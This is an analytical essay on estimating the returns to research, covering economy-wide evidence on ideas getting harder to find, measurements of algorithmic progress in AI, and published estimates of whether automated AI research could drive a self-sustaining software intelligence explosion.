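Fort and colleagues make the most direct challenge, pointing out that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas and have to assume that growth in ideas turns into growth in output one for one. Any slowdown caused by regulation, weaker competition or anything else therefore appears in β. An economist can always fit the data by picking a different β for each period and industry, but β has to be constant in the equation.

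Fort and colleagues tested the two steps separately, using records of all private US employers and their patents from 1977 to 2021. Research spending rose about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as in the earlier study. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. This ratio fell only among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on, and even there the quality-adjusted measures rose. After controlling for research spending, they found a significant long-run decline in patenting in only 2 of 18 specifications.

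The second step had not weakened either. Sales per worker grew faster at companies whose stock of patents grew faster, and the relationship was strongest in the most recent years. However, the growth left over after accounting for patents fell. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

If outside forces held growth down, the economy-wide estimate of r is too low. If they lowered TFP growth by half a percentage point a year, for example, ideas would have contributed 2.1 percent a year instead of 1.6, and the simple division would give an r of 0.49 instead of 0.37. For r to reach 1, outside forces would have to have lowered growth by 2.7 percentage points a year, more than all of measured TFP growth.

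The findings on patents are also more compatible with a low r than the paper's title suggests. If patents per unit of research effort stay constant, doubling all the research ever done doubles the stock of patents. But r depends on how much the doubled stock improves technology, and it exceeds 1 only if technology more than doubles. Fort and colleagues relate productivity to the percentage growth of a company's patent stock, and adding one percent to a stock takes more patents as the stock gets bigger. The relationship could hold steady for decades while each percent of growth required more and more patents and research. Exponential growth would then get harder to sustain even if individual ideas were as easy to find as before.

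Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, raise a similar disagreement using evidence on US agriculture. They reject the claim that research productivity is falling, arguing that it depends on how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. But they accept that research effort has risen considerably relative to productivity growth, in farming and in most other sectors. A forecaster needs only that comparison to estimate r, not a definition of an idea.

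### What is known about λ

This evidence does not determine the duplication exponent, λ. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists had not agreed on a value, and offer 0.75 as an alternative. The choice hardly affects r, because a lower λ lowers the estimated β in nearly the same proportion.

Fort and colleagues provide more direct evidence by estimating the percentage increase in a company's patents when its research spending rises by one percent. This elasticity was 0.26 in the late 1970s and 0.48 in the 2010s, so doubling research spending would have raised a company's patents by about 20 percent in the earlier period and about 40 percent in the later one.

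These numbers measure something narrower than λ. A company may obtain fewer patents because a competitor filed first, which is duplication across the economy, but a regression on single companies captures it poorly. Fort and colleagues also caution that their estimates are not causal. They cite Hausman and colleagues (1984), who found that the elasticity fell among 128 firms between 1968 and 1974, so even its trend depends on the sample and period. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues cite work by Akcigit and Liu (2016) that suggests companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. That would put λ below 1, but it doesn't show by how much.

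### From economic growth to AI forecasts

The exponents in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4) give an r almost equal to the economy-wide value. The paper nonetheless concludes that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, because research effort would grow much faster. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, but the paper estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once the AI total becomes comparable to the human total, overall effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

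One can calculate the effort the projection needs by first assuming that TFP normally grows 1.6 percent a year. A century of progress in a decade then means growth ten times as fast for ten years, which raises the level of technology about fivefold.

1. To make growth ten times as fast at the outset, R^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so research effort must rise about 22-fold.
2. To keep growth at that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow 2.4/0.75 = 3.2 times as fast as technology, which comes to about 67 percent more each year.
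3. Over ten years, that multiplies effort by about 170. By the end, research effort is roughly 3,600 times what it is today.

A 3,600-fold increase is impossible for human researchers but may be possible for AI systems. If AI research labour equalled all human research labour and then grew tenfold a year, it would supply the initial 22-fold increase in about 16 months. In this projection, better chips and software keep the supply of researchers growing, so the acceleration does not have to sustain itself and is consistent with an r far below 1.

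The result is sensitive to λ. With the same r but λ = 0.4, the value in *GATE*, the initial increase would have to be about 320-fold instead of 22-fold. Research may also be limited by something other than labour. According to the paper itself, progress is likely to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower where research requires slow or costly experiments, as in drug development.

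In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that the low returns found by Bloom and colleagues do not rule out explosive growth, defined in the paper as gross world product rising by more than 30 percent a year. They take r to be about 0.32, but their model adds a second feedback. Output funds more capital as well as research, and if AI can do people's work, capital includes the workforce.

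In the model, output equals A × K^b, where K is the stock of machines and computers and b is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by one percent. If investment in both research and capital doubles permanently, K eventually doubles and A is multiplied by 2^r, so output is multiplied by 2^(r+b). If r + b is greater than 1, output more than doubles, which funds a still larger increase in investment. With r = 0.32, growth accelerates if b is above 0.68.

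The usual argument for a b of 1 is that building a second copy of every factory, and running a second copy of every AI worker in it, should double output even with no new ideas. Limited land or energy could keep b below 1, but the acceleration would stop only if b fell below 0.68. This threshold is much easier to pass than the r of 1 that AI software needs on a fixed stock of chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu then assume no technological progress. Growth could still exceed 30 percent a year with a savings rate of about 20 percent if an AI worker as productive as the average American cost $15,000 to build, because the workforce would multiply fast enough. They derive the $15,000 figure from estimates of the brain's computing power. So their argument about the world economy, unlike the argument about AI software, does not depend on r. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive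 growth this century at about even, and warn that the forecast extrapolates economic models beyond the range in which anybody has tested them.

### Carrying the exponents to faster growth

Forecasts extrapolate beyond that range by different amounts for each exponent. In the projection of a century in a decade, technology rises about fivefold, compared with threefold in the US record. Assuming that ideas keep getting harder at the same rate over that stretch is a guess, but a fairly ordinary one. Research effort, however, rises by a factor of thousands, compared with 23-fold in the record, and the first 22-fold increase takes a year or two instead of most of a century. The value of such a sudden increase depends on λ, which the historical record does not determine.

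The delay between research and its effect on growth is another difficulty. For semiconductor TFP, Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with research done five years earlier. This lag doesn't affect r when effort and technology both grow at steady rates, because it only shifts one series against the other. But in a forecast that fits a century into ten years, a five-year lag is half the period. Unless AI also shortens the time between discovery and use, much of the benefit would come after the decade ended.

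Some evidence suggests that the general form of the equation holds at different rates of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that models of this kind account for both the gradual acceleration of growth when technology limited the size of the population and the fairly constant growth of recent times. But that history only covers growth rates from almost zero to a few percent a year, and historians dispute the older data. It is much stronger evidence that more people produce more discoveries than it is for any particular exponent. In their survey of estimation methods, Erdil and colleagues give more reasons for caution, including too little good data, the risk of using the wrong model, and inputs and outputs that rise together too closely to separate their effects.

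The economy-wide r of 0.3 to 0.4 is therefore a reasonable assumption for how much research it takes to raise technology across a whole economy, but a poor guide to how quickly a large influx of AI researchers would raise it. For AI software, it shows little more than that returns can be low. Returns in software may be closer to those in semiconductors, where the same method gave an r of 2.6 or higher, or they may differ from both.

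## Measuring how fast AI software improves

Estimating r for AI itself requires the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A. Researchers infer this rate from how quickly compute requirements fall for a fixed level of performance. If the best method of 2020 needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and the best method of 2022 needs 10, A has risen tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

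Exact matches between old and new models are rare, so many researchers fit a statistical model to a large set of models. In the simplest version, a model's score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in training compute and by another fixed amount each year. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points, and a year adds 5 points when compute stays the same. A year of better software is then worth half of a tenfold increase in compute, which is again about 3.2 times (the square root of 10). Like TFP, this estimate is a remainder, so it includes anything other than compute that raised the score.

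### The main estimates

Early estimates came from image classification. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match the 2012 classifier AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 per year. They warned that this might greatly understate progress. The comparison can only begin once some system has reached the chosen level of performance, so it leaves out the research that made that level possible. Reaching it with older methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute.

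*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several later estimates. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Forecasters often round this to a threefold improvement each year.

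Developers now spend heavily on post-training in addition to pretraining, which includes teaching a model to reason through problems before it answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a software improvement rate of about 3.5 times a year for both stages combined, from *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). If training compute grew 4.5 times a year, software would account for 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizon.

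Another difficulty is that models soon score close to the maximum on any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, software contributed 0.30 units of improvement a year and compute contributed 0.27. With compute again growing 4.5 times a year, this split implies that software improved by a factor of about 5.3 a year.

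The highest central estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay by Anson Ho. His best guess for all of training is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a statistical model, and he acknowledges that it is somewhat arbitrary.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Improvement per year | Interval |
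|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet-level image classification | 1.7 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizon | about 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | General capability | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

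Several of the central estimates are near three times a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share many of the same problems. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them equally at other work. Some direct comparisons use so few models that they give absurd results, including an improvement of 30,000 times a year.

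Ho's 2024 statistical study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has shown that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. For example, a small model may attract attention only if its software is unusually good. If such models fill the low-compute end of the dataset, the calculation underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

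Individual cases at least make it plausible that AI software improves severalfold each year. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The later model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a two- to fivefold improvement per year.

### Improvements that depend on scale

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a model released six years after GPT-2 would be a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and Ho finds it hard to see a million-fold difference in their designs. One possible explanation is that a few improvements save a larger proportion of compute as training runs get bigger. Their measured benefit would then grow every year even if nobody discovered anything new.

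In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced newer methods with older ones, one at a time. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer methods had each saved less than half the compute.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, but together they made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues could not test, such as better data, brings the total gain to about 76 times, or about 1.5 times a year over eleven years. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times for the same period.

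To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes. They measured excess error, meaning the error above the minimum that the unpredictability of text allows. The Transformer's excess error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute:

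1. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount of compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39.
2. Dividing by C shows that the Transformer's advantage is proportional to C^0.39.
3. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

In the experiments, the gap widened from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to a training budget typical of 2023, the total gain from all the improvements is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributes another 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and they multiply to a combined factor of about 1,309. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 does not depend on scale. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930 and the scale-dependent part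 at 2,700, which leaves the same 2.6.

The extrapolation is long. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the 2023 budget was roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to a measured point. That is only 1.8 to 2.6 times per year, so the evidence still supports fairly fast progress at the frontier. But Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap between them and Transformers.

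Their results also show that the definition of A is ambiguous, because measured progress depends on which older model is the baseline. Some modern Transformers use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. If developers train these models with more compute every year, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. Forecasters who extrapolate the 63 percent rate may be predicting ever larger gains over a technology that nobody uses any more.

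Scale dependence also undermines the usual definition of effective compute as the product of A and training compute T. If capability depends only on that product, a 1 percent gain in either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues assume this when they use experiments with more compute to estimate the value of better algorithms, but they acknowledge that the two effects can differ if algorithms help more at larger scales.

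### What would happen if compute stopped growing

A toy example shows how far this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. With A at 1,000 and T at 10, capability is 100, and doubling A changes nothing because the training run is too small to make full use of the algorithms. Raising T to 100 then increases capability to 10,000.

An analyst may assume that capability is proportional to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is compute. If ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold with no change in algorithms, the analyst will wrongly credit the extra factor of ten to better algorithms. This apparent algorithmic progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

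In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. With A at 10 and T at 100, researchers could raise capability from 1,000 to 10,000 by improving A tenfold. If T stayed fixed, they could not raise it further, however productive their research was.

The experimental results are less extreme, since the Transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparisons. Still, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. On the most pessimistic reading, only the 2.6-fold gains would have arrived without growing compute. Over eleven years, that is about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the number of AI researchers a laboratory could run would double in eight years.

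A good reply to this reading is that laboratories looked for methods that worked at large scale because they expected to have much more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods suited to the compute they already had, and we cannot tell from the historical record how many they would have found.

A scale-dependent method requires a lot of compute, but it doesn't require compute to keep growing. A developer still using LSTMs with a 2023 budget would have gained roughly 352-fold in efficiency by switching to an early Transformer, without buying more chips. However, Gundlach and colleagues identify only two large scale-dependent improvements in eleven years. They add that researchers may overlook others because the benefits look modest, or even negative, in small trials.

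Epoch AI provides a little evidence that progress can continue without much more training compute. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. So 9 percent a year is probably too low a forecast for software progress on fixed chips, but a threefold rate taken from a period when compute grew rapidly could easily be too high.

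### How much of the progress is better data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from better training data. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, and generate new examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. Chan and colleagues avoid this naming problem by counting better data as a software advance.

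Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how much compute the choice of training data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute needed to train BERT. Distillation therefore helps a developer catch up with an existing model much more than it helps the leader build a better one. An estimate based on how little compute later developers need to match an old result can be correct and still overstate progress at the frontier.

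Patel and Han directly compared data with model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

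Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold evidently didn't multiply, since that would have given a 44-fold gain. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in scores, but effects that add up in a test score need not multiply as savings of compute.

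The experiment is weak evidence about the largest models. Its biggest runs used less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful filtering may help them more than large ones. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment that trains only small models can't show these benefits.

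Even so, better data could explain part of what Gundlach and colleagues did not account for. They left data out of their 3,360-fold total because the estimates were too uncertain, and they put its contribution at no more than threefold. Ho's figure of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times their total, so a 6.5-fold gain from data at the frontier would close the gap. Patel and Han found a gain almost twice that large at small scale. Ho is not fully convinced, however, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

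Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that automated researchers could make many such improvements to data by trial and error, training on different datasets and comparing the results. That would favour faster progress. But most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can extract only so much from a fixed amount of text. Once selection reaches that limit, progress would depend on new sources, such as synthetic data, which the experiment did not test.

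### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

The estimates so far concern training, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on inference efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the prices companies charge to run open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The study tracks the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, then removes the effect of cheaper hardware, a factor of about 1.3 a year. The remaining efficiency gain is a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

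This is close to the estimates for pretraining, although it covers only open models over about a year and a half. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and the score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes the difference to cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and developers' willingness to spend more on training to save on inference.

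Developers can make that exchange by training a small model for much longer than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. The paper cites Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who found that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. The same laboratory could then run about ten times as many AI researchers, although its training would be less efficient.

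Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also take substantially more compute to run, because they produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. A measure of training efficiency counts this move as a large gain, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run fewer of the improved AI researchers at once.

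*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives half the weight in its estimate to *The Price of Progress*. It splits the other half equally among the estimates for pretraining, for image classification and for the gains that do not depend on scale. The result is that AI software improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

Including the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years lowers the average, because that figure covers only the progress left after removing everything that depends on scale, while the other three figures estimate total progress. Without it, the same weights give about 3.0 times a year. Including it makes sense as a rough allowance for what might happen if compute stopped growing, but then the average no longer describes how fast software has actually been improving.

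## Estimating the returns to AI software research

If AI software becomes three times as efficient every year, r is about 1.6 when research effort doubles each year and about 0.5 when effort grows tenfold each year. Estimates of r for AI therefore depend as much on how one counts effort as on how one measures progress.

r compares doublings with doublings, so both growth rates have to be logarithmic. The unit here is the log point, the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Doubling in a year is 0.69 log points, tripling is 1.10 and a tenfold rise is 2.30.

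### Counting research effort

The simplest measure of effort is headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. A middle value is about 2.4-fold, or 0.86 log points. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses almost the same figure, 0.85, for OpenAI. These figures cover all employees, so if sales and support staff grew faster than research staff, 0.86 overstates the growth in research effort, and an r calculated from it is too low.

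Headcount also ignores compute. A researcher with more chips can test more ideas, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine the inputs into an index, in which each input's growth counts in proportion to its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here g is a growth rate, S is a share of spending, L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is inference compute used in research. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two-thirds on experimental compute. Staff then contribute 0.29 log points a year to the growth of research effort and compute contributes 0.79, for a total of 1.08.

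The weights come from a standard result about a laboratory that buys a given amount of research at the lowest possible cost:

1. The last dollar spent on each input must buy the same amount of extra research, m. Otherwise the laboratory could get more for its money by moving a dollar from one input to another.
2. If X is the quantity of an input and p its price, an extra dollar buys 1/p units, so (∂R/∂X)/p = m.
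3. Multiplying both sides by pX gives (∂R/∂X)X = m × pX, where pX is the amount spent on that input.
4. The input's elasticity is (∂R/∂X)(X/R), so the left side equals the elasticity times R. Spending on each input is therefore proportional to its elasticity.
5. If doubling every input doubles R, the elasticities add up to 1, and each equals the input's share of spending.

For example, if compute is 70 percent of the budget, 10 percent more compute raises research effort by about 7 percent. The assumption in step 5 is harmless because R is only an index. If twice the effort yields less than twice the rate of discovery, λ accounts for the difference.

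The assumption that companies minimise costs is less safe. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when companies don't optimise, the shares still reflect what managers believe each input is worth. But managers can be wrong, and they can't always act on their beliefs. If a company wants more chips than suppliers will sell it at the going price, another dollar spent on chips would help more than another dollar spent on salaries, so compute's share understates its elasticity. If the company has bought chips before it needs them, the share overstates the elasticity.

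Erdil and colleagues point out that doubling a large research budget may not double the real inputs, because large buyers can push up prices. One could instead measure effort by total spending and subtract the growth of input prices. But AI research has no ready-made price index, and compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

### What companies spend on research

Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute's share of that total is 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill use the average of these figures, 67 percent. This is consistent with a separate estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries made up about a third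 of the cost of training models.

A better-known figure is the 2025 estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90 percent. "Experiments" here covers all training that did not directly shape a publicly released model, so it presumably includes failed and abandoned models. Cunningham and colleagues report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models.

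The 90 percent is experiments' share of compute, so it can't serve as a weight in the index. If compute were two-thirds of research spending, experiments would account for 60 percent of that spending.

No published figures show what share of research spending goes to the inference compute that runs AI researchers. This mattered little until coding agents became common. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, an annual rate of more than nine log points. Even if this input averaged only 5 percent of research spending, it would raise the growth of effort from 1.08 to about 1.5 log points. Threefold progress would then imply an r of 0.7 instead of 1.0.

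Cunningham and colleagues leave this surge out, partly because the spending share is probably still low and partly because their figure for progress dates from 2024. They assume total effort triples each year, an increase of 1.10 log points.

### Dividing progress by effort

The table divides three rates of software progress by the headcount figure and by Cunningham and colleagues' figure for total effort. The lowest rate counts only gains that did not depend on larger training runs, the middle one is the common threefold estimate, and the highest is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training.

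| Software progress per year | Log points | r if effort grows 0.86 a year | r if effort grows 1.10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Threefold | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Tenfold | 2.30 | 2.68 | 2.10 |

Disagreement about progress affects r far more than disagreement about effort. The highest rate of progress is more than 25 times the lowest, while the two growth rates of effort differ by less than a third. The choice of input measure determines whether r is above 1 only in the middle row, but that row uses the most common estimate of progress.

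Each of these ratios compares figures measured on different bases. The 9 percent and threefold rates are for progress since 2012, but the headcount figure is for a few companies after 2022, when they were hiring very quickly. If research effort grew more slowly over the longer period, the first two rows understate r.

Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 in a rough test of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, which requires s × r to exceed 1. As before, s is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1 percent gain in software efficiency. They don't claim that r is exactly 1, which would be an odd coincidence.

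Cunningham and colleagues estimate s from a survey of engineers at Anthropic, who reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between early 2025 and 2026, so each point added about 9 percent to productivity. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes s about 0.56. If r is 1, the product of r and s is well below the threshold. If r is above about 1.8, the same estimate of s would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. They think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, so the true product is probably lower. Still, their negative answer depends on the value of r, and one published estimate of r is 1.89.

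### Published estimates

Erdil and colleagues compare four methods of estimation. The naive method is the division in the table. Linear regression starts by taking logarithms of the idea production function:

log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log R − β log A

It then finds the values of λ and β that best fit the data. This works badly if R and A have both risen smoothly, because the last two terms then move together. Maximum likelihood needs a lot of data. It models progress as partly random, with an upward drift, small fluctuations and occasional jumps, and chooses the parameters that make the observed record most probable. Bayesian inference starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the available data, even if there are few.

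The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a 2024 summary of Erdil and colleagues' results, explains how they converted those points into compute. A doubles when a change improves play as much as doubling the compute would. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

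The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.54 to 1.12, so r is probably below 1, though the data don't rule out a higher value. The estimate measures the returns to running more tests. Because each test is an experiment that uses compute, this is not the same as the returns to adding programmers while the number of computers stays fixed.

Erdil and colleagues had much poorer data for the other four fields they studied: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), linear programming (a kind of optimisation) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). For each, they had only an average growth rate of efficiency and a count of the people publishing relevant papers. The Bayesian estimate for each field therefore uses a single data point, which is too little to check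 how well the model fits. All four median estimates are above 1, but none significantly so. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the chess data are better.

Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to language models, again measuring effort from the field's publications, and repeated it for vision and reinforcement learning. The intervals in the table are 90 percent intervals, except the one for chess.

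| Field | r, Erdil and colleagues' 2024 analysis | r, Ho and Whitfill's 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.54 to 1.12) | not studied |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not studied |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | interval of 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | not studied | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | not studied |

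Language models are the most relevant field and the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1. That interval covers uncertainty within the model, but not doubt about whether publications are a good measure of effort or whether the idea production function describes AI research well. In their example of accelerating progress, Chan and colleagues use the exponents λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields.

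As a partial check on their method, Erdil and colleagues also applied it to the US economy and got a median r of 0.25, somewhat lower than the value Bloom and colleagues found. So the high values for software do not come from a method that inflates every estimate of r.

### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson start from these results and adjust them for what the data leave out. They consider the vision estimate of 1.4 the most relevant available to them, and add their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median improvement on problems with large datasets was 28 percent a year. The numbers of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4.

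That figure deserves little weight, and Eth and Davidson advise readers to be especially skeptical of it. Converting both rates to logarithms lowers it to about 3.6. Most programmers don't do research on algorithms. Nearly half the families also hardly improved, so the same division would give an r close to zero for them.

They then make three adjustments:

- They raise r by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training. These include fine-tuning, software that lets a model use tools, and methods that make it run faster.
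- They raise it by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities, since the data only measure how cheaply a system can reach an old level of performance. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.
- They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because, in the scenario they consider, the stock of chips no longer grows.

The adjustments are judgements, and the final range does not follow from them arithmetically. Applying both increases in full to the vision estimate would give 5.6, well above the top of the range. Eth and Davidson halve r to account for fixed hardware, but give no calculation to support that amount. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is at least decently likely, and that nobody can be confident either way.

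The published figures are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related forecast from 2025, acknowledges that it draws heavily on the 2024 estimates, as does Eth and Davidson's paper. Ho and Whitfill reused the statistical method behind those estimates and the same kind of data. An error in how all these studies count research effort, for instance, would affect nearly every value of r above 1.

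### The effect of growing compute

Compute is probably the largest source of error. Chan and colleagues observe that existing estimates come from a period when compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from, or depended on, having more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high for a world in which the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips does not.

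The earlier index shows how large this error could be. With software progress held at threefold a year, dividing by headcount growth gives an r of 1.28. Adding compute to the index lowers r to 1.02, which is the return when staff and compute grow together. If staff account for a third of research effort, doubling staff alone raises effort by only a third of a doubling, and r falls to 0.34.

Ho and Whitfill apply this last correction to their own estimates. Dividing by three lowers r to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for vision. Only the top of the interval for language models, at 1.07, is still above 1. The correction assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and always to the same degree, which is disputed.

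So I don't think the estimate of 1.89 can by itself support a forecast of acceleration on fixed chips. Such a forecast also needs an argument that compute contributed little to past research, or that AI researchers would need much less of it. Eth and Davidson offer a version of the second argument. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers might choose more informative experiments, find bugs before running them, or stop them as soon as the result is clear.

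They also acknowledge a problem that the correction doesn't address. As compute grew, researchers could look for methods that worked at each new scale, where the easiest improvements hadn't yet been found. With a fixed stock of chips, they would run out of new scales to explore, so β might be higher than in the past. This too would make historical estimates of r too high.

### Missing progress and missing researchers

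Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates neglect progress outside pretraining, such as post-training and better software for using tools. These estimates also leave out any extra benefit from more capable AI researchers.

But these corrections are easy to count twice. Ho's tenfold rate already covers all of training and measures general capability, so multiplying its r of 2.10 by Eth and Davidson's adjustments would count many of the same gains again. Moving from threefold to tenfold progress roughly doubles r, about as much as either adjustment would. Any estimate that includes additional progress, such as gains from post-training, must also include the people and compute that went into it.

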